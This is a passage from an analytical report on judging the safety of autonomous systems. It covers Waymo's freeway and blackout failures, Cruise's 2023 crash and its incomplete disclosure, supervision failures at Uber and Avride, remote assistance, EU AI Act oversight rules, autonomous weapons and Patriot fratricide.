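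### Freeway construction zones

The freeway case has the fullest record of a fault being repaired and then recurring. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 times that its cars entered construction zones the following spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active work lanes.

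Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It told NHTSA that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. All three recalls therefore involve how the cars ranked competing aims. Better sensors alone would not have fixed the other two faults, because the car in San Antonio had detected the water and the cars in the school-bus recall had stopped or were stopping for the bus.

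The rest of the sequence ran as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | The software update begins |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 29 June | Every driverless car has the update |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
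| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Press reports, including Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, date Waymo's return to freeways to July. The June date probably refers to the first cars back on the road, and the July date to wider service.

The June update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles near construction, and Waymo arranged for more help from remote staff. In November, after these changes, three cars still drove into the closure on Route 101, and on Interstate 280 a car tried to get around a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars slow or hold the vehicles behind them.

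California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to stop its driverless freeway operations, concluding that they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering places where people were working. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The same day, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). It continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

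Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and press accounts of the Interstate 280 incident mention none. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That description is hard to accept for construction zones, where the same kind of error had occurred in April, May and November and had already led to a recall.

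The lack of injuries is good news but weak evidence of safety. Even if all 16 entries (13 in the spring and three in November) ended without a collision, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 17%, because at that rate 16 entries would still all avoid one 5% of the time. Waymo's favourable crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't help here.

Waymo's two latest recalls are from 19 November. One concerns cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns how cars respond to people directing traffic by hand at intersections. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished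 its update for this problem on 6 November.

### When many cars fail together

Five cars made mistakes on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on one day near Burlingame. These clusters suggest that the mistakes were not independent. Cars with the same software tend to respond in the same way to the same arrangement of cones, so each arriving car can repeat the error. The confidence interval for Waymo's serious crashes does not cover this kind of common-cause failure.

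A useful measure is the number of cars that make a mistake before the operator stops the rest. If an operator learns of the first entry within a minute and closes that stretch of road to the whole fleet, only one car may make the mistake. In these three cases the number was five, seven and three, although the cars in Phoenix may have entered at different places. Emergency officials in California can now tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must also answer calls from the police and fire services within 30 seconds.

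A shared fault can also make many cars stop at once. In 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stalled across its Wuhan fleet, and Waymo's cars in San Francisco have shut down during a power cut. Stopping is usually the safest response to a fault in a single car, but a hundred stopped cars can block ambulances, and a passenger whose car stops in a fast lane is in danger from the traffic behind. These stoppages would barely affect a crash rate, because a stationary fleet adds no miles and may have no collisions.

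An assessor should ask what all the cars depend on at the same time, such as a data centre, a mobile network, a map or the latest software update. For each one, the operator should be able to say what the cars do when it fails and how long staff would need to clear the whole fleet from the road. Sending a technician to each stopped car works for three cars, but 20 technicians who each need half an hour per car would take ten hours to clear 400.

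### Cruise's crash in 2023

Every repair described so far depended on somebody reporting the fault. Cruise, then a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, gave regulators an incomplete account.

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact, and it was designed to move out of traffic after such a crash. That is sensible after most minor collisions, but the robotaxi did not detect that she was underneath it.

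Another driver was largely at fault for the first movement, but Cruise's software, which ran in the whole fleet, was at fault for the second. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November to change how the cars respond after a crash.

The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the initial stop, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging to officials. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, and Cruise soon halted driverless service nationwide. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

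A single low-speed crash would have had little effect on Cruise's average. Cruise lost its permits because the crash revealed a fault that every car shared, and because the DMV could no longer rely on what the company told it. Waymo's record is better in this respect because its recall reports, though written by the company itself, give dates, numbers of cars and causes that outsiders can check against later events.

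### Who can permit a driverless car, and who can stop it

The power to act on such faults is divided, and it differs a good deal between countries.

| Place | Before driverless service begins | After a fault comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets safety standards | NHTSA can investigate, demand information and order a recall |
| California | The DMV issues permits for testing and deployment | The DMV can restrict or suspend the permits |
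| Texas | A 2025 law requires state authorisation for commercial service | The state can restrict or suspend the authorisation |
| European Union | An authority approves the type of vehicle | Authorities can require corrections or withdraw approval |
| United Kingdom | The government authorises the vehicle under a 2024 Act | The government can suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| China | Companies need permits, largely city by city | Authorities can suspend or withdraw permits |

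Under the US federal system of *self-certification*, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards if it sees a reason to. NHTSA's September 2026 audit of Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, began one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. By then the public was already riding in the car. An audit can show whether the manufacturer had sound evidence for its declaration, but the federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, so a car could meet all of them and still drive into a construction zone.

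State permits fill part of that gap. In California, a company needs a deployment permit from the DMV to offer a commercial driverless service, and a separate authorisation from another state agency to carry paying passengers. California DMV (2021) explained these requirements when it issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo. The DMV can then limit where the cars go without ending the service. It took away all of Cruise's driverless permits but left Waymo free to drive on city streets. Waymo provides over half a million rides a week across its markets.

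In the school-bus case, the Austin school district had no such power. It could only ask Waymo to stay off the roads at certain hours, and Waymo refused. When California's DMV barred the company from freeways, Waymo had to comply. The DMV's authority applies only in California, so Waymo's decision to stop freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas was voluntary, and the company can choose when to restart them.

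The EU, the UK and China all require approval before use. In the EU, an authority examines the design, the test results and the manufacturer's safety management before the vehicle goes on sale. The UK's full scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act was due in 2027, with a separate permit scheme for passenger services starting before then. Prior approval should catch faults that are present from the start and that testers think to look for. It also delays any benefit from cars that would have been safer than human drivers.

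Approval before use helps less against faults introduced later. Waymo's school-bus fault came with a routine software release, years after its driverless service began. International vehicle rules that the EU applies require manufacturers to have an audited process for updates and to check whether each update affects anything the authority approved. Such a check probably would not have caught the Waymo fault, in which a change in predictions triggered an old feature, since Waymo's own release process missed it.

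After a repair, it matters most who decides that it worked. In June Waymo made that decision itself and returned to freeways nine days after it began the update. Under the November order the DMV decides, at least for California. The restriction has no end date, and before it is lifted Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. An assessor should check how many real or staged closures that evidence covers. If the cars used to fail at one closure in 50, a test at 20 closures would show no failures about two times in three even without a repair. It would take about 150 closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the repair had helped.

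## Testing whether human supervision works

Waymo's freeway repair in June 2026 included extra help from remote staff. Companies often cite this kind of human supervision as a safeguard, but its value depends on whether the person can prevent harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

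### Four tests

Gaube and colleagues measure oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having somebody in the role is not enough. The overseer must receive the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and a suitable action must be available. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching. For a machine that moves, these conditions amount to four tests.

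| Test | What to establish | Sign of nominal supervision |
|---|---|---|
| See the problem | Which problems reach the person, and how soon | The person sees only cases that the AI flags |
| Understand it | Whether the person can tell a fault from normal running | Nobody has defined what a fault looks like |
| Act in time | Whether the person has the authority, the controls and enough seconds | The person has to telephone for permission |
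| Stay attentive | How many faults the person catches late in a shift | Nobody has measured it |

To prevent harm, supervision has to pass all four tests in the same event. If it passes each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it prevents the harm in only 81% of cases (0.95⁴). At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, operators who were unsure of the AI's valve movements telephoned a manager before stopping it, so supervision there was weak on the second and third tests.

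*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" and describes reviewers who lack time, evidence or authority. The description could fit people who approve anything from heater settings to weapon strikes.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's argument

*Automation bias* is relying too heavily on an automated system. A supervisor may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that reliance grows with each satisfactory use, while serious failures are too rare to correct it. Their paper contains no new measurements and relies on earlier research, including a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. That review found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

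The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why reliable automation can make the supervisor's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator therefore spends most of the time watching for rare faults, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep this up for more than about half an hour. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over the hardest part of the work, often in unusual conditions, with manual skills that have faded from lack of use. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

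Suppose a test car makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles. At an average of 20 mph, its safety driver has to step in once every 500 hours, or about once in three months of full-time work. If the driver misses 5% of the errors, there are 5 crashes per million miles (100 errors × 0.05). New software makes errors ten times rarer, so the driver has to step in only once in two and a half years. If the driver now misses half of them, there are still 5 crashes per million miles (10 × 0.5). The same formula applies to a chemical plant's safety trip, except that a person's failure rate may rise when they are needed less often.

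### A driver on board: Tempe, 2018

A person behind the wheel is better placed to intervene than any other supervisor in these cases, with a full view of the road and a working brake pedal. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how supervision can fail even then. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road.

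The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*, and the system alerted the operator about a second after recognising the emergency. Volvo's built-in automatic braking was also off while Uber's system was driving.

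The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. At 40 mph, a car covers 17.9 m every second, so the timeline translates into these distances:

| Event | Time before impact | Distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect Herzberg | 5.6 seconds | 100 m |
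| Software recognises an emergency | 1.2 seconds | 21 m |
| Operator receives an alert | About 0.2 seconds | 4 m |

A driver who takes three seconds to notice a danger and react travels 54 m before the brakes act. Hard braking, which slows the car by 7 m/s every second, takes another 23 m, for a total of 77 m. If the operator could have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, there would have been room to stop even with this slow reaction. By the time the software classified the situation as an emergency, the car could not have stopped in time even if the operator had reacted instantly. Supervision therefore depended entirely on the operator's attention, the fourth test, because the alert came too late to make up for a lapse.

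The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for not adequately overseeing its operators or guarding against their complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have noticed that the first was looking at a phone. Fortune (2019) also reports that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

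### A driver on board: Avride, 2025 to 2026

Avride's robotaxis carry passengers in Dallas through Uber's app, with an operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with an operator in that seat. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes videos of cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026) found only one crash record that mentioned the operator trying to intervene, although others may have tried.

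The Autopian suggested that the monitors might not have been paying attention, but called this speculation. Avride gave another explanation for some of the incidents in August, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). Its software could move a car sideways so abruptly that the operator had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". For example, if two cars are 1.2 m apart and one steers towards the other at 1 m/s, they touch in 1.2 seconds, so even an alert operator could fail the third test.

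The recall covers only sideways movements, so it doesn't explain the collisions with objects ahead. One difficulty is that an operator cannot immediately tell whether the car will brake. At 30 mph, a car that brakes gently, slowing by 3 m/s each second, has to begin about 30 m before an obstacle. Hard braking has to begin by about 13 m. An operator who waits to see whether the car brakes normally therefore has 17 m, or 1.3 seconds, to realise that it hasn't and press the pedal. An operator who steps in sooner may be overriding a car that is working properly.

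The 16 crashes do not show how good the monitors were overall, because they leave out every crash that a monitor prevented. If the cars made 20 dangerous moves, the monitors stopped 20% of them, but if the cars made 1,600, the monitors stopped 99%. Avride reviewed its near misses and its *disengagements*, the occasions when automated driving ended, but its recall report gives no totals for either. The report also says NHTSA cited 21 incidents, not 16, and does not explain the difference.

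Avride's remedy includes a collision warning for the operator. The warning helps only if it comes early enough for the operator to react and works when the driving software is wrong. Avride says the faulty software could make inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence", so a warning that relies on the same predictions might not sound in those cases.

### Remote assistance: the wrong answer in Austin

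Waymo's driverless cars rely on *remote assistance*, in which staff elsewhere answer a car's requests for information or suggest a path, usually without steering it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these staff respond to requests rather than continuously monitoring the cars, and that the software can reject their advice. The arrangement therefore fails the first test for any problem the software doesn't recognise. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, for example, nothing prompts it to request help.

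According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus facing the opposite way on 12 January 2026. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out when the Waymo's software sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a human agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus.

The agent who made this error had enough time, because the car was standing still and could have stayed there. The agent either did not see the signals or misunderstood them, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not establish which. The error was also the reverse of automation bias, because the software had correctly stopped the car and the agent's answer set it moving. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can introduce errors, so an assessor should count the interventions that made things worse as well as those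 that helped.

Five human drivers also passed the bus. Three passed it before the car sent its question, a fourth before the agent replied, and the fifth while following the Waymo. The agent's answer was therefore no worse than what many drivers on the street did. But a remote agent answers for many cars, so the same misunderstanding can recur across the fleet.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), every company said its software would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case is a counterexample. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the findings come largely from the companies' own letters.

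His office also raises the delay in the connection. Companies disclosed average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. A car at 40 mph travels 5.4 m in 300 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal if someone were steering it remotely. When a stationary car is waiting for a yes or no, the time the agent takes to study the picture matters far more. Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely at up to 10 mph, but Tesla did not give the senator a figure for its delay.

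Requiring a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus would delay the car by a few seconds. If each agent is wrong once in 100 times and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 times. The benefit would be much smaller if both relied on the same unclear image.

### Remote assistance under load: the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stopped in the road until they received a response.

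Waymo has kept to this explanation, repeating it to a state regulator in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and to San Francisco's supervisors in March. In a regulatory filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the peak of the outage and said over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves fewer than 64 stops, which is consistent with the 62 or 63 manual retrievals in later accounts. No outsider has published data on the queue, so the explanation is plausible but not independently confirmed.

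The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled in the event. The filing counts stops, and one car could have stopped several times.

The authority reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders. Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed answers on that line too. This was a common-cause failure, because the surge that stalled the cars also delayed the people trying to get them moved.

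Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

### How many agents a fleet needs

The average number of agents busy at any moment is

busy agents = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

The companies keep their real request rates secret, so the rates in this example are invented. If 3,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help once an hour, 25 agents are busy on average. If each car needs that help every five minutes, the average rises to 300.

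Waymo said in February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The 70 include a team that handles crashes and calls from emergency services. The figure covers only agents on duty at one time, although KQED wrote that Waymo "employs 70 remote operators".

Seventy agents could easily handle the hourly rate if the cars made their requests independently. An average of 25 agents would be busy, and the number would usually stay between about 15 and 35. But in a power cut, many cars need help at the same time. Seventy agents who take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute, so they need about 21 minutes to help 3,000 cars once. If each car could go only five minutes between requests, it would spend about 16 of those 21 minutes waiting, so roughly three-quarters of the fleet would be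 standing still at any moment.

This does not reconstruct the December outage, because only part of Waymo's fleet was in San Francisco and the company told the supervisors that it can add agents as demand rises. But it would not say how many it had added to handle surges.

Waymo's other remedy was a software update that gives cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This may well help more than extra staff, because halving the requests halves the number of agents needed. But it also removes some of the checks Waymo had introduced as a precaution. An assessor should therefore count crashes and near misses at unlit signals after the update, as well as stalled cars.

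### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
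- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

These abilities correspond well to seeing, understanding and acting. The Article is weaker on attention, because people who know about automation bias can still suffer from it. It also doesn't set a maximum number of machines per overseer or a minimum time to react. It doesn't apply directly to robotaxis, because the Act leaves the technical requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle law. The Act now treats machinery in a similar way.

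Gaube and colleagues add that oversight can work at more than one speed. An overseer may correct a single output as it happens, while engineers study results over days or weeks and then change the system. In Avride's case, the operator often had too little time to intervene, but the safety team could compare crashes with disengagements and near misses. This slower oversight protects future road users but comes too late to prevent the crashes being studied.

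The framework comes with a template for recording who watches what, who may intervene and how. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. These trials suggest the template helps find gaps, but they did not measure whether it reduces harm.

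### What improves supervision

Gaube and colleagues and Kasneci and Kasneci both cite studies in which an AI's explanations did not reliably lead people to trust it only when it was right. Kasneci and Kasneci instead recommend making people write a reason in their own words before a high-impact action. For example, a remote agent might have to record the position of a school bus's stop arms before answering whether the bus's signals are active. This would be practical when the car is stationary, but Avride's monitors would not have time to do it in the 1.3 seconds available to them.

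Gaube and colleagues recommend alerts that put the most urgent problem first, clear rules for when to intervene, training on which signs matter, and feedback on how past decisions turned out. They also warn against productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the AI's output. For example, an employer that counts answers per hour gives an agent a reason to answer a question about a bus without a second look.

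An operator can measure attention directly by staging faults. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A robotaxi company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into its agents' queue, and a company with drivers on board could stage faults on a closed track. By the rule of three, an agent would have to answer 300 such scenes without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that their error rate is below 1%. The scenes should appear at the beginning and end of shifts and during busy periods.

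### When a safe stop matters more than a watcher

Money for better supervision may be better spent on the machine itself, if the machine can be made safe without a supervisor. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That would have protected her whether or not the operator was looking at a phone. In January 2026, NHTSA began investigating a Waymo car's collision with a student in Santa Monica. The NTSB (2026) reports that a remote agent called emergency services after the impact and later had the car move to the curb.

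Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that AI should only support human decisions in high-risk operations, but they acknowledge that autonomous systems can act faster than people can react. Their rule is hard to apply to emergency braking, where the stakes are high and there is no time to consult anyone. Human supervision is more useful when the machine can wait safely, such as before it restarts after a fault.

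An automatic stop can create new dangers, depending on where the machine stops. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure. In San Francisco, vehicles that stopped this way blocked junctions that ambulances and fire engines needed. A video described in the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026) shows a Waymo blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. A car that stops on a railway crossing endangers its passengers, and some chemical processes heat up dangerously if their cooling stops.

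Several companies told Markey's office that if their cars lose contact with remote staff, they reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. Markey objects in his report that this assumes a car can find somewhere safe without help. An operator can test this on a closed road by cutting the connection in three situations (in a fast lane, at a dark junction and beside a blocked shoulder) and recording where the car stops and how long staff take to move it.

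## Judging autonomous weapons, where harm is intended

Any injury that a robotaxi causes counts against it, but a missile that destroys a tank and kills the crew has done what its users wanted. Assessors therefore cannot judge a weapon's AI by counting deaths and have to look for other failures. The weapon may hit the wrong target, such as a civilian, a friendly aircraft or a soldier who has surrendered. It may cause escalation by provoking return fire or widening a conflict that its owner wanted to contain. Or it may act outside its orders, attacking in a place or at a time that no commander authorised.

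The evidence is also much poorer than Waymo's crash record. Armies rarely publish how many autonomous weapons they launched or what those weapons hit, and both sides in a war have reasons to distort their accounts of a strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a given attack. We therefore usually can't compare the rate of harm with a human baseline, and the judgement depends more on what the AI is allowed to decide.

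### Four functions

AI in a weapon can perform up to four functions:

- **Navigation.** The AI keeps the weapon on course, for example by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground.
- **Following a target that a person chose.** An operator marks an object on a screen, and the software keeps it in view and steers towards it.
- **Choosing a target within an area.** People set the area and the kinds of object to attack, and the AI picks the individual object.
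- **Deciding to fire.** The AI starts the attack without waiting for approval.

Diplomats and campaigners generally call a weapon autonomous if it both selects and attacks targets without human approval. The operator who switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A system that selects a target but waits for a person to approve the attack still has a human in the loop. Some autonomous weapons follow fixed rules and contain no AI.

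| System | What the machine does | Independently confirmed | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defences in automatic mode, such as Patriot | Chooses among approaching objects and fires | Official US and British reports describe how Patriot worked in 2003 | Armies' and manufacturers' interception rates |
| Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars | Chooses a radar and attacks it | The type of target and the method are long established | How well it tells one radar from another in combat |
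| Kargu-2, a loitering munition in Libya | Disputed | UN investigators reported its presence | That it attacked people without an operator |
| Drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine | Follows a target that an operator chose | Journalists report use on a large scale | Large gains in the share of drones that hit |
| Russian Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia | Navigates, and perhaps chooses a target and attacks it | Reporters saw AI computers in two wrecks | That one drone chose the target in a strike that killed three people |

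Air defences have automatic modes because a missile can arrive before anyone has time to approve a response. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. These systems look for fast objects on threatening paths, which few civilian objects resemble, and they have mostly used fixed rules. Their history is therefore good evidence about automated firing but weak evidence about learned models.

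A *loitering munition* circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, homes in on radar transmissions. The Turkish Kargu-2 is more contentious. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that such weapons had hunted down retreating forces and could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody or had chosen a human target by itself. STM, the manufacturer, says an operator has to approve each attack.

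### Drones in Ukraine

Radio jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator just before impact. With *terminal guidance*, the operator marks the target while the link still works, and the drone's software completes the attack. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this final stage was the only part of an attack in which either side had so far used machine vision on a large scale.

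A person chooses the target, but may lose the ability to cancel the attack. A drone that locks on from 500 m away and flies at 25 m/s takes 20 seconds to arrive. If an ambulance stops beside the target during those seconds and the link is down, nobody can call off the attack.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Even if those figures are right, they measure whether the drone reached the target its operator marked, which could be the wrong vehicle.

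The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men, may have gone further. Ukrainian officials and experts say an operator sent the drone to the station, where it picked its final target, probably propane tanks. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands air defence in Zaporizhzhia, called the development a danger to the whole world, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*.

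The evidence varies in strength:

- Reporters saw and photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.
- Ukrainian investigators say the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. If so, nobody was steering them at the end. But a drone that flies to fixed coordinates by matching pictures of the ground would also need a camera and a computer, and no antenna.
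- The investigators say they read unencrypted files in the drone's computer, including terrain images, and that its code showed which kinds of target it had learned to attack. This is the most direct evidence that the drone chose a target. It comes from one side in the war.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these deaths as the first documented. Bondar also says the strike is probably the first documented case, but cautions that the Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage.

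If the Ukrainian account is correct, the AI did not make a mistake, because it went where people sent it and found the kind of object it was trained to find. A human pilot with the same orders might have killed the same three people, so the case is stronger evidence that the technology is in use than that it misidentifies targets.

The design could still fail, because the drone uses one camera both to work out where it is and to identify what to attack. If smoke or snow causes it to mistake one district for another, it will look for fuel tanks in the wrong place, and a limit on its permitted area could rely on the same wrong position.

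International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes two other Russian drones that use the same Nvidia computer, the V2U and the MS001. It also cites a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that the V2U chooses its own targets. Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. As of August 2026 there were no reports of deaths in those tests.

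### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best official findings on automated targeting concern a much older system, the US Patriot air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary found that Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification rules were meant to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry judged them too broad for the threat from Iraq. The jet also did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself as friendly, probably because its equipment had failed.

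The crew, who were the humans in the loop, then had about a minute to decide whether to act on Patriot's wrong classification, and they fired. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. In between, on 24 March, a US F-16 pilot saw on his instruments that a radar had locked on to his aircraft and fired at the source, which was a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. All of these forces were on the same side, but the F-16 incident shows how one system's automatic action can draw fire within seconds. The same sequence could start a battle between two hostile countries that are still at peace.

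A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software, which shows how an organisation can build in automation bias. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With 60 Patriot units deployed, radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

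### How a 99% accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

The same arithmetic applies to any weapon that searches an area. Suppose the area contains 100 valid targets and 9,900 other objects, and the weapon's classifier labels 99% of each group correctly.

- The classifier correctly flags 99 of the 100 valid targets.
- It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 others, which is another 99.

It has made 198 target calls, and half are wrong. In general,

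share of target calls that are right = s × p ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

where *p* is the proportion of objects that are valid targets (the *base rate*), *s* is the proportion of valid targets that the classifier flags, and *f* is the proportion of other objects that it flags by mistake. With *s* at 99% and *f* at 1%, the result depends heavily on where the weapon is used:

| Valid targets in the area | Target calls that are right |
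|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

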